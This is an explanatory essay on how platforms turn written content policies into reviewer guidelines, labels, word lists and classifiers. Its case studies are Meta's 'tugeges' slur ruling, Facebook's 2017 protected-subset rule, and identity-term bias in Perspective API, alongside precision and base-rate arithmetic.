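# Content moderation precedents for turning written policies into enforcement classifiers

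## How a written policy becomes an automatic filter

Content moderation means deciding what an online platform will carry and what it will remove. Platforms publish their rules in ordinary prose, but the people who write the rules see almost none of the posts. Frontline reviewers and software make nearly all the decisions, one item at a time. Someone therefore has to turn the rules into instructions for reviewers and then into a program, which can remove things that the written rules allow.

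Meta, which owns Facebook, defines slurs in its policy as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, and it keeps a list of them. In early 2024 it added "tugeges", which it had translated as an insult to the Kikuyu, Kenya's largest ethnic group. In February 2025 a Facebook user commented on a Kenyan politician's surprising endorsement, saying that only "tugeges", meaning the politician's own supporters, would believe one explanation of it. Software found the word, removed the comment and put a strike on the user's account, and a moderator upheld the removal on appeal. *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, a December 2025 ruling by the Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's moderation decisions, found that the comment had broken no rule. By 2025 many Kenyans used the word for anyone who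 votes out of blind loyalty. Meta had already dropped it from the list that July, after the Board asked about it, and the comment was restored five months after it was posted.

The mistake was in the list. The software matched a word and the moderator followed internal guidance, so the error could happen without anyone misreading the published rule.

### From policy to action

The written policy states publicly what a platform forbids and what exceptions it allows. Meta's policy depends on words like "intimidation", which a reader has to interpret. It allows slurs when the speaker is condemning the word, reporting on it, or using it to describe themselves or in an empowering way. These exceptions depend on the speaker's purpose, but the later steps in building the filter rely mostly on the content of the post.

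The platform next writes reviewer guidelines, which are detailed, often unpublished instructions for applying the policy to a single item. A large platform needs hundreds or thousands of people to reach the same verdict on the same post. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, a paper on a small moderation model, explain that platforms therefore intend these documents as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to judgement. The codes grow longer as their writers try to cover every edge case, but they tend to omit the reasons for the rules. A reviewer who meets a case the writers did not foresee has to follow the literal wording, or escalate the case if the guidelines provide for that.

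Reviewers then label examples. A label is one verdict, by a person or a model, on one example, and a classifier learns from thousands of them. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes how the company also uses reviewers' everyday decisions as training data. If reviewers consistently make the same mistake, the classifier learns it as though it were the policy.

Labellers also disagree, mostly where the policy is hard to apply. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators separately labelled every post in a test set drawn from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on all the posts in the "safe" group but disagreed on 163 in the moderated group, mostly over rudeness, intolerance or threats. A third annotator settled the disagreements. A contested post can therefore carry the same label as an obvious one, and the classifier cannot tell them apart.

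Even the wording of the question put to annotators changes their answers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes projects that collect annotators' own beliefs about, say, hate speech from projects that ask them to apply one fixed view. A platform enforcing its policy needs the second kind of label. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues found a subtler problem using four simple rules they invented for office clothes, school meals, pets in flats and forum comments. Some participants read the rule and judged whether an item broke it. Others only reported whether the features named in the rule were present, and the researchers applied the rule to their answers.

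The feature-spotting answers produced more violations under all four rules, although the two procedures should logically agree. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on those answers also made more false accusations, and they lost about as much accuracy as when the researchers discarded half or more of the training data. The participants were crowdworkers judging made-up rules, and the gap for text was one of the small ones, so the numbers may not carry over to a real platform. The direction of the gap is still worrying, because a builder who asks labellers "does this contain X?" instead of "is this use of X forbidden?" should expect a filter stricter than the policy.

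*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most annotation projects also do not record which guideline led to each label. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, its reviewers do mark the policy that a post violates. That helps, but the policy's name does not show which exception a reviewer overlooked.

A builder can then use a word list, a classifier or both. With a word list, any text that contains a listed term is removed or sent to a further check. The list needs no labels and anyone can read it, but it ignores meaning. In March 2025, when the US Defense Department was purging diversity material from its websites, Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, found that an image of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, had been marked for removal, apparently because the file contained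 the word "gay". Photos of a dredging project seem to have been marked because an engineer in them had the surname Gay, and a photo of biologists seems to have been marked because they were recording the size, weight and gender of fish.

An enforcement classifier is a model that scores how likely an item is to break the policy. It can use context that a word list ignores, but it learns whatever patterns separate its labelled examples, and vocabulary is often the easiest pattern to find. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects people who quote abuse in order to object to it. Someone who reports having deleted an insulting comment may repeat the insult, and classifiers have flagged such reports as toxic, although platforms including TikTok allow for speech that answers abuse in their policies. *HateCheck*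 (2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, checks for reliance on vocabulary with near-identical pairs such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants", because a classifier that relies on the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong.

Before a platform can act on a classifier's scores, somebody must choose a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. A rule against slurs contains no number, so whoever runs the classifier makes this choice. The threshold determines how many permitted posts the platform will wrongly act on for each forbidden post it catches. Large platforms often use the scores to sort items, removing some automatically and sending others to a person.

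A human reviewer may not see enough context to correct the software's mistakes. In an Oversight Board case about an Argentine protest poem posted as a series of images, Meta's software flagged the one image that contained two slurs. The reviewer saw only that image and ruled that it broke the policy.

An appeal is the last chance to notice a mistaken removal, and it works only if the second reviewer can compare the item with the policy itself. In the Kenyan case, the moderator who heard the appeal was bound by the same list that had triggered the removal. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) concerns five more posts, including a clip of a drag queen using a Greek slur self-referentially. Meta's written exceptions covered all five, but Meta removed them and restored them only after the Board brought them up. Cases like these reach the Board because somebody persisted, so they are poor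 evidence of how common such mistakes are, which has to be measured by counting them.

### Counting the errors

A filter makes a false positive when it flags an item the policy allows, and a false negative when it misses one the policy forbids. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the policy. Recall is the share of policy-breaking items the filter flags. The base rate is the share of all items that break the policy before any filtering, and it affects precision far more than most people expect.

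Suppose a policy forbids 1,000 of 1,000,000 documents, so the base rate of in-scope documents is 0.1%. Suppose also that a filter has 98% recall and a 2% false positive rate, meaning it wrongly flags 2% of the documents the policy allows.

| | In scope | Out of scope | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 980 | 19,980 | 20,960 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 979,020 | 979,040 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

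Only 980 of the 20,960 flagged documents belong there, which makes precision 4.7%. More than nineteen removals in twenty are mistakes. Yet the filter gives the right verdict on 98% of all documents, and that is a figure a developer could honestly report. (A filter that flagged nothing at all would score 99.9%.)

In general, with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

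When b is tiny, the false positives in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true positives in the first. To reach even 50% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the filter in the table would need a false positive rate about 20 times lower. The same filter would reach 98% precision if half the documents were in scope, so a test on a balanced sample reveals little about performance on real text. Reading a score as a probability requires the same caution. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, normalised the API's scores against a dataset that was half toxic.

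Real base rates can be this low. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets sampled from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% were hateful. If the filter from the example were used on that day's tweets, one in eight of those it flagged would be hateful. None of the classifiers the researchers tested had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Many of the highest-scoring false positives were crude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group, and others quoted hate without endorsing it.

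The scores were still useful for ranking. About half the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%, a small enough set for people to read. This is a reason to add a second check. If the 20,960 flagged documents above went through another filter with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 960 in-scope documents and 400 others would remain flagged. Precision would rise to 71%, but 20 more in-scope documents would be missed. Independence is a large assumption, because two classifiers trained on the same labels will tend to misclassify the same documents.

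Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that enforcement precision on Facebook was around 91% at the end of June 2026. Precision reflects how often enforcement was mistaken, but it doesn't measure recall, the share of violating posts that were caught. A platform that acted only on the most blatant posts could have very high precision and still miss nearly all violations.

### Concept, definition and instrument

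All these counts assume that someone knows which items really break the policy, which is hard to know for a word like "hateful". Social scientists have a vocabulary for this problem because they have spent decades measuring things such as ideology and democracy. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concept, the broad and often disputed idea that people have in mind. Someone narrows the concept into an explicit definition, and someone else then builds an instrument, the procedure that produces the measurements.

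In moderation, the concept might be hate speech as people commonly understand it, and the written policy defines it. Everything after the policy is the instrument, because Wallach and colleagues count both annotation guidelines and classifiers as instruments.

The distinction separates two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is about whether the definition captures what people care about, which anyone with a stake in the matter can argue. The other is about whether the instrument follows the definition. In the Kenyan case, the Board found the rule on slurs clear enough, but the instrument failed. A classifier may also follow a bad definition perfectly, in which case retraining won't help. If nobody has written an explicit definition, the instrument, such as a word list, becomes the policy, and outsiders have trouble finding the choices built into it.

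### Drift

Drift is the gap between what the written policy says and what the filter removes, and it can exist from the day the filter launches. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's published definition of toxicity required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its annotators, however, could apply the label on either ground alone. Comparing the labelling instructions with the definition would have exposed this gap before launch.

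Other gaps between the policy and the filter develop over time, even if the two matched at first. Words change meaning. Platforms also revise their guidelines, and Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, observe that relabelling the old examples is often impractical, so a new model may learn partly from superseded rules. A provider may also retrain the classifier without telling anyone, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, so that a threshold chosen for the old version flags different content. A check before launch can't catch these changes. Catching them takes repeated tests against the current policy, which cost money. Meta audits its slur lists, but how often depends on the staff and regional expertise it has available.

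The type of gap is not always clear. The Board accepted that "tugeges" could have counted as a slur around Kenya's 2022 elections. It was sure that the word no longer did by February 2025, and thought the listing was arguably already out of date when Meta made it in January 2024.

### The same chain for training data

A language model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next word in pretraining data, a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A hazardous-knowledge filter removes text from that data that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Researchers have already published such filters for biology. Like platforms, the builders of these filters need a definition of hazardous knowledge, instructions for whoever labels the example documents, a word list or classifier, and a threshold, all for a kind of text that is probably rare. Much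 of the material is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work such as vaccine research as well as harmful ends, so the exceptions to the definition are very important. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a toxicity filter wrongly removes text, the model cannot learn from it. The same applies here, and unlike a platform user, a researcher whose vaccine paper was wrongly removed would have no removal notice to appeal against.

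## Facebook's hate speech rules and the guidelines its reviewers followed

In 2008 Facebook's reviewers worked from a single page. It listed things to remove, such as nudity and images of Hitler, and ended with an instruction to take down anything else that made them uncomfortable. Dave Willner, who joined the content team that year, described the page to the investigative news outlet ProPublica. He and his colleagues replaced it with a rulebook of about 15,000 words, and by 2017 the company had hundreds of rules. One of them protected white men but not black children from hate speech.

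### From standards to rules

Legal theorists would call the last line of that early page a standard, which states a purpose and leaves people to work out what it requires, as "don't drive too fast" does. A rule, such as a limit of 65 miles an hour, names something anyone can check. Rules are easy to enforce and leave little room for whim or prejudice, but a speed limit penalizes some safe drivers and misses one doing 60 in thick fog. A standard would cover that driver, though two police officers may disagree about how thick the fog was.

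Standards were enough for Facebook while most of its reviewers were recent graduates in California and most of its users were American students much like them. Then it opened offices in Dublin in 2009 and Hyderabad in 2010, and its users spread around the world. Willner argued for rules on the grounds that forty people told to delete racist speech will not agree on what is racist. The new rulebook therefore avoided value judgements where it could and described things a reviewer could see. Willner's example was that you can tell people to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes.

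While training Facebook's review team in India, trainers gave one group a list of observable signs that a picture was too sexual. The list ended with a catch-all for anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two, the number of wrong decisions jumped because reviewers were following the catch-all and removing pictures of people kissing with open mouths.

Some concepts converted into rules fairly well. An outsourcing firm's version of Facebook's guidelines, leaked in 2012, treated a threat as credible if it specified any three of time, place, method and target. A threat to stab a named woman at a fraternity party meets that standard. A threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve also specifies a method, a target and a date, so the guidelines added a requirement that the threat be possible to carry out.

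Bullying was harder to judge because it usually involves unequal power and a history between two people, and a reviewer can see neither. Facebook settled on removing a post if a private individual reported that it was about them and that they didn't like it. Jud Hoffman, who ran the policy team, was sure that people used this to get harmless posts removed.

Facebook wrote its internal reviewer guidelines first and based its public Community Standards partly on them. It kept the guidelines secret, so users who read the published policy could not tell how reviewers would apply it.

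### The rule on combined groups

In June 2017 ProPublica published some of the training material. One slide had a question about which of three groups Facebook protects from hate speech. The choices were female drivers, black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

Facebook's reviewers first checked that a post contained a forbidden kind of attack, such as a slur, a curse or a call for violence. They then looked at how the post described its target. The protected categories were race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. The group was protected if every trait in the description was on that list. Otherwise, it was only a "subset" of a protected category, and the post could stay up. Age was not on the list, as ProPublica explained in a follow-up.

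| Target | First trait | Second trait | Protected in 2017? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race: on the list | Sex: on the list | Yes |
| Black children | Race: on the list | Age: not on the list | No |
| Female drivers | Sex: on the list | Driving: not on the list | No |
| "Radicalized" Muslims | Religion: on the list | Radicalization: not on the list | No |

The last row comes from a real case. After a terrorist attack in London, the US congressman Clay Higgins wrote a post calling for the killing of all "radicalized" Muslims, and Facebook left it up. When the Boston poet Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, Facebook removed the post and disabled the account for seven days. The only trait in "white people" is race, which is on the list of protected traits.

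The rule gave Facebook the consistency it needed, because a reviewer in any country could get the answer from the list without knowing who had persecuted whom. Fortune (2017) remarked that the rule perhaps made more sense as an algorithm than when applied to real people and real offensive posts.

A person familiar with the decision about subgroups told ProPublica that those such as "female drivers" had not seemed especially sensitive, and that the default was to allow speech. This reasoning has some merit, because a qualifying word often shows what a speaker objects to. For example, someone complaining about Muslim extremists may well be complaining about extremism.

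The rule checked only whether a description included an unprotected trait, not whether that trait changed the reason for the attack. Someone who abuses black children is unlikely to be objecting to their age, yet the rule allowed attacks on black children while banning attacks on black people as a whole. Adding a trait could remove protection but never restore it, so people could abuse a protected group without breaking the rule by adding an unprotected word.

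Reversing the formula so that one protected trait was enough would have covered black children, but also female drivers, radicalized Muslims and a good deal of ordinary political argument. To separate these cases, a reviewer has to ask why the speaker is attacking the group, and the rulebook was designed to avoid such questions.

The slide drew two distinct objections. One was to the definition itself. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told ProPublica that such colour-blind rules "protect the people who least need it". Facebook had decided to defend all races and sexes equally, so its rules also protected white men. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, defended this result as a drawback of having one standard for the whole world.

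The treatment of black children is a different matter, because people attacked for their race lost protection when the attacker also mentioned their age. Nothing in Facebook's stated aim called for that. The formula was colour-blind here too, since it protected black men and left white children unprotected.

Bickert also said that Facebook audited every reviewer's work weekly to check that they followed the rules consistently. Those audits could not have found this fault, because a reviewer who left up abuse of black children was following the rules.

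Facebook handled other hard cases by adding exceptions. After large numbers of Syrians arrived in Europe, it created a "quasi-protected" category for migrants, which protected them from calls for violence and dehumanizing generalizations but not from milder insults. Users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", because the ban applied to the noun. Reviewers can quickly check whether a word is a noun or an adjective, but that is a poor measure of how dehumanizing a remark is.

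### Ranking hate speech by severity

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting its software delete hate speech without human review, so its even-handed rules now governed automatic removals too. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) describes an internal chart from June 2020, at the height of the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which showed that the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". According to a company document from April 2020, later obtained by The Washington Post, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of expressions of contempt, inferiority or disgust aimed at white people and men. The period the document covers is unclear.

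Facebook's rules only partly explain why its removals were lopsided. According to the Post, the software was better at finding common, milder insults such as "men are pigs" than rarer and nastier ones. Facebook had also stopped it from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't distinguish when people were using a slur positively within their own community. This precaution was reasonable, but it made removals more lopsided overall.

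Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The others were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who broadly agreed.

In December 2019 the team proposed that the software should automatically remove attacks on only five groups (black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people of mixed race), along with direct threats against anyone. Facebook would act on other attacks only after a user reported them. Executives rejected most of the plan two months later. The Post's sources said the executives feared protecting some groups over others, and a briefing document warned of objections from "conservative partners". Facebook's spokesman said the full plan would have meant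 fewer automatic removals of, for example, statements that women are inferior, which is consistent with the Post's description of the plan.

Facebook did adopt a smaller change. It scored types of attack by severity, and its software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about "Whites", "men" and "Americans". Dwoskin and colleagues report that this meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The comments still broke the written policy, and users could still report them.

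Facebook left the policy unchanged but deliberately changed its filter to depart from it, so that removals would better match the harm the policy was meant to prevent. This made the published rule a worse guide to what Facebook would remove.

Meta's current policy, *Hateful Conduct*, fixes the best-known fault in the earlier rules, which left black children unprotected. It treats age as a protected characteristic when a post mentions it along with another one. It also offers "some protections" for unprotected characteristics such as occupation when they are mentioned along with a protected one, but it does not specify which protections, so it remains unclear how far female drivers are covered.

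Part of the old subset rule remains. The ban on the most severe attacks does not apply to groups "representing less than half of a group", an exception presumably meant for targets like radicalized Muslims. But black children are also fewer than half of all black people, and the published text does not explain how to tell the two cases apart. Meta's internal guidance may explain the difference. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* reported in January 2025, when Meta loosened the policy, that the company still gives moderators separate instructions.

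The policy now has two tiers of severity, based on the kind of attack regardless of the target. This can produce a different order from the 2020 scores, when Facebook gave "Gay people are disgusting" a higher priority for automatic removal than "Men are pigs". Read literally, the current policy puts "Men are pigs" in the top tier because it compares people to animals, while "Gay people are disgusting" seems to belong in the lower tier, if it belongs in either.

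### Spotting features and judging violations

Facebook asked its reviewers to report what they could see in the content, and a formula then determined whether it broke the rules. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this kind of division of labour in an experiment, which found more violations when people identified features than when they judged violations directly.

The researchers used 2,000 pictures or comments for each of their four invented rules, and 20 people labelled each item under each procedure. Every rule listed three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation. The features for forum comments were threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. The participants who judged violations directly also ticked the features that justified their verdicts, so the researchers could compare the two groups feature by feature.

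For 11 of the 12 features, participants who only described the item said yes more often than those who had the rule in front of them. The two procedures gave significantly different results for only 3.5% of comments, but for 37.8% of individual meals and 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

Telling participants what the features were for did not close the gap. The people who identified features might have lacked context, since "high skin exposure" means one thing at a party and another in an office. The researchers therefore told a third group the purpose of the features, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or whether a comment was respectful. For comments, the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Asking for the verdict before or after the features also made no significant difference.

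The researchers suggest that people making judgments give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone. The results fit this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly.

When the researchers tested models against people's verdicts, training on feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels did. For comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by about 2%, while training the smaller model on verdict labels improved it by about 5.5%, though results on this dataset were noisy. Balagopalan and colleagues name the Perspective API as a real system that uses feature labels to enforce rules.

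The researchers picked items in which a listed feature could arguably be present, so a random sample of posts would probably show a smaller gap. They also counted the verdicts as correct, which is fair if the aim is to reproduce human rulings but does not show that the rulings were wise.

Their rules also had no exceptions. When any one feature is enough to condemn an item, people who are too quick to say a feature is present will always make the filter stricter. In Facebook's formula, spotting an unprotected trait excused the post, so being too quick to see one would make the filter more lenient. The direction of the error should therefore depend on whether a feature condemns or excuses the post.

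### The case for detailed guidelines

None of this is a reason to go back to one page of rules. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* calls labels that record annotators' own beliefs "descriptive" and labels that apply one fixed view "prescriptive". (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, to mean spotting features.) To compare the two, the researchers gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 people. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to say whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

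Average agreement was 73.9% in the opinion group, 72.5% in the group with the short definition and 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.20 for the opinion group, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for the detailed guidelines. The short definition did not improve agreement, and people seem to have relied on their own views instead. Labellers who are given only the published policy will probably show similarly low agreement.

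Reviewers can all agree on a label that is wrong. Twenty reviewers trained on Facebook's slide would presumably have agreed almost perfectly that abuse of black children could stay up. But guidelines do make some mistakes possible to find. A disagreement between people giving opinions may not involve a mistake, but when reviewers applying guidelines disagree, either someone has misapplied them or the guidelines are unclear, and both can be fixed. Facebook often sent the same post to several reviewers and had a supervisor look again if they differed. That can expose a vague rule, but reviewers will agree on how to apply a clear, bad rule, so the problem will be missed unless someone compares the rule with its purpose.

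In this case outsiders spotted the unequal treatment from a single slide. If reviewers had still been removing whatever made them uncomfortable, the same unequal treatment could have been spread over thousands of decisions, with no written rule to cite. Correcting it would also have been much harder than adding the word "age" to a list.

The two experiments use different terms, but their findings are compatible. Detailed guidelines make annotators agree more, and asking whether content breaks the rule keeps them from flagging too much. Someone building a classifier would therefore probably do best to write detailed guidelines and still ask annotators whether the content breaks the rule, though neither experiment tested that combination. Balagopalan and colleagues regard even the prescriptive labels as factual, because the annotators were deciding whether a tweet was hate speech, not whether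 it violated a rule.

Precise rules also matter for appeals. In 2017 Facebook usually did not tell users which rule they had broken, and they could not appeal the removal of a single post. Leslie Mac, who ran a subscription service supporting black liberation, lost access to an account after writing that white people's silence about public racism "is violence". The post did not appear to break any rule, and Facebook restored the account after the news site TechCrunch wrote about it. With a specific rule to cite, Mac could have argued the point without a journalist's help, and a second reviewer could have checked it. Such an appeal can correct a misapplied rule, but it would not have helped someone appealing over abuse of black children, just as an appeal did not help the Kenyan commenter.

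## Perspective API and comments that name an identity

Early versions of Perspective API, which Jigsaw built to recognise abusive comments, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Jigsaw's definition of abuse didn't mention sexuality. The high score came from the examples the classifier had learned from, so the fault couldn't be found in the tool's documents. In Facebook's case, anyone who saw the training slide could tell that the rule left black children unprotected.

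### What Perspective measured

Perspective was an API, a service that other programs could call over the internet. A website sent it a comment and received a score between 0 and 1 for "toxicity", along with scores for narrower attributes such as threats, insults and profanity. The website set its own threshold and decided what to do with comments that scored above it.

Perspective API launched in February 2017, and news organisations such as The New York Times and Spain's El País adopted it. It was free, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It processed only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit missing from its documentation.

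Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its labelling scheme counted a comment as toxic if it met either condition. The difference affects a lot of ordinary speech. Friends who swear at each other are rude without driving anyone away, so their comments are toxic under the labelling scheme but not under the definition. The same is true of a courteous comment that makes somebody want to leave.

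*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Among the comments that Perspective scored high and people did not find toxic, 82% stood out for their profanity. One was "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Labels that count rudeness alone as toxicity would produce this pattern, but so would a classifier that had learned to give comments with swear words high scores.

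The condition that a toxic comment be likely to make people leave a discussion was itself doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Abuse repels some readers but holds the attention of others, so an annotator who looks only at the text has to guess which readers Jigsaw had in mind.

### Why the word "gay" raised the score

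Within months of Perspective API's release, outsiders noticed that it gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that named certain identities. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) lists scores from August 2017, when "I am a white man" received 0.66 and "I am a white woman" received 0.77. "I am a woman" scored twice as high as "I am a man".

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw traced the cause in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

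Those figures can be used to estimate how often a comment containing the word "gay" was toxic. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, roughly 58% of its comments containing the word were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). It would have included about 370 toxic comments with the word and 270 harmless ones. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for other terms. The estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

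| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

When a word appears mostly in insults in the training data, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The model in this case was a neural network that could use context, but its training data contained too few harmless examples to make context necessary. Toxic comments also tended to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in both vocabulary and length.

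The fault came from which comments happened to be in the training set, and every label could still have been correct. If people on talk pages used "gay" mostly as an insult, the raters were right to mark those comments as toxic, and checking their labels would not have revealed the problem.

### A test made of templates

Ordinary comments contain few harmless uses of identity terms, so they are a poor test of whether a classifier handles such uses properly. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote template sentences and filled the gaps with terms from a list of 51 they had drawn up. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whichever term fills the gap, and "I hate all ___" is always toxic. The templates produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

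A fair classifier should make mistakes at the same rate for every term. The researchers measured how far theirs fell short with what they called the false positive equality difference:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate over all the template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate over the sentences that contain the term t. The formula adds up the absolute differences between FPR and FPRₜ for all the terms. If three terms had false positive rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the overall rate were 0.2, the differences would be 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the sum would be 0.4. A matching formula does the same for false negatives.

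A low sum means that mistakes are spread evenly across terms, but there may still be many of them. A classifier that flagged every sentence would have a false positive rate of 1 for every term, so its sum would be zero. The sum also depends on the threshold, which Dixon and colleagues set at the score where the classifier's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal.

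Many websites used Perspective's scores to sort comments without setting a threshold, so the researchers also needed to measure how well the scores ranked comments. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Calculating the AUC separately for each group can hide the bias completely. In a simulation by the researchers, comments containing "tall", "average" or "short" each had an AUC of 0.93, even though everything containing "short" scored too high. Toxic comments about short people still outranked harmless comments about short people. The problem appeared only when the researchers mixed the three groups, because harmless comments about short people then outranked toxic comments about everyone else, and the AUC fell to 0.79. They therefore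 proposed a "pinned" AUC, which mixes comments containing one term with an equal number from the whole set. (They later published a critique of it, because it is sensitive to how many toxic comments each group has.)

### Adding harmless examples

The researchers added training examples that made harmless use of the words the classifier had wrongly learned to associate with toxicity. Labelling more talk page comments would have been expensive because harmless comments containing these words were scarce, which had caused the problem. The researchers instead took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were non-toxic. A check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for the whole dataset, and they did this separately for texts of different lengths.

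Extra text might have helped regardless of its content, so the researchers trained another classifier as a control, adding 4,620 passages chosen at random from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three versions ten times because training involves randomness.

| Measure | Original | Repaired | Random control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
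| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Sum of differences in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |

The repair reduced the false positive difference by 29%, while the random passages slightly increased it. The improvement therefore came from adding harmless uses of these particular words. The additions were less than 4% of the training set and needed almost no new labelling.

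No distance in the formula can exceed 1, so the sum for a single classifier tested on 51 terms could not reach 74. The published figures are presumably totals over the ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 14.5 percentage points before the repair and 10.4 points after it, so most of the bias remained.

Adding only harmless examples could have trained the classifier to miss real attacks on gay people. There was no sign of this for the terms the researchers tested, because the false negative rates did not become more uneven.

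The repair barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments, which was 0.960 for the original classifier, which treated "gay" as an insult, and 0.959 for the repaired one. Comments containing the word made up 0.5% of the data, far too few to noticeably affect the overall score. A developer who looked only at this AUC would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and might even have preferred the original classifier.

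### The same repair in the live tool

The classifier in this experiment was a research model, though the same people built Perspective. Two years later, they tested the live tool in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), comparing Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained using the same kind of repair.

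They used template sentences again. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing the term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it, as it should, and how often it scored higher than a harmless sentence without it. For an unbiased tool, the second figure would be about 50%. The second figures given here are calculated from the paper's "average equality gap", which measures their distance from 50%.

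| Term | Scored below toxic sentences without the term: first model | Sixth model | Scored above harmless sentences without the term: first model | Sixth model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| homosexual | 43% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| gay | 57% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| lesbian | 67% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| bisexual | 97% | 99% | 85% | 91% |

In the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" outscored a toxic sentence about someone else more than half the time. The sixth model mostly fixed this, but it still scored a harmless sentence containing "gay" higher than other harmless sentences 97% of the time. The word raised the score, though usually not enough to put a harmless sentence above a toxic one.

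Both models scored "bisexual" too high, even though the word was less common in toxic comments on the Wikipedia talk pages than in comments generally. Counting words would therefore not have marked it as a problem. Perhaps the network treated it as similar to "gay". Balancing the counts one word at a time did not fix the error.

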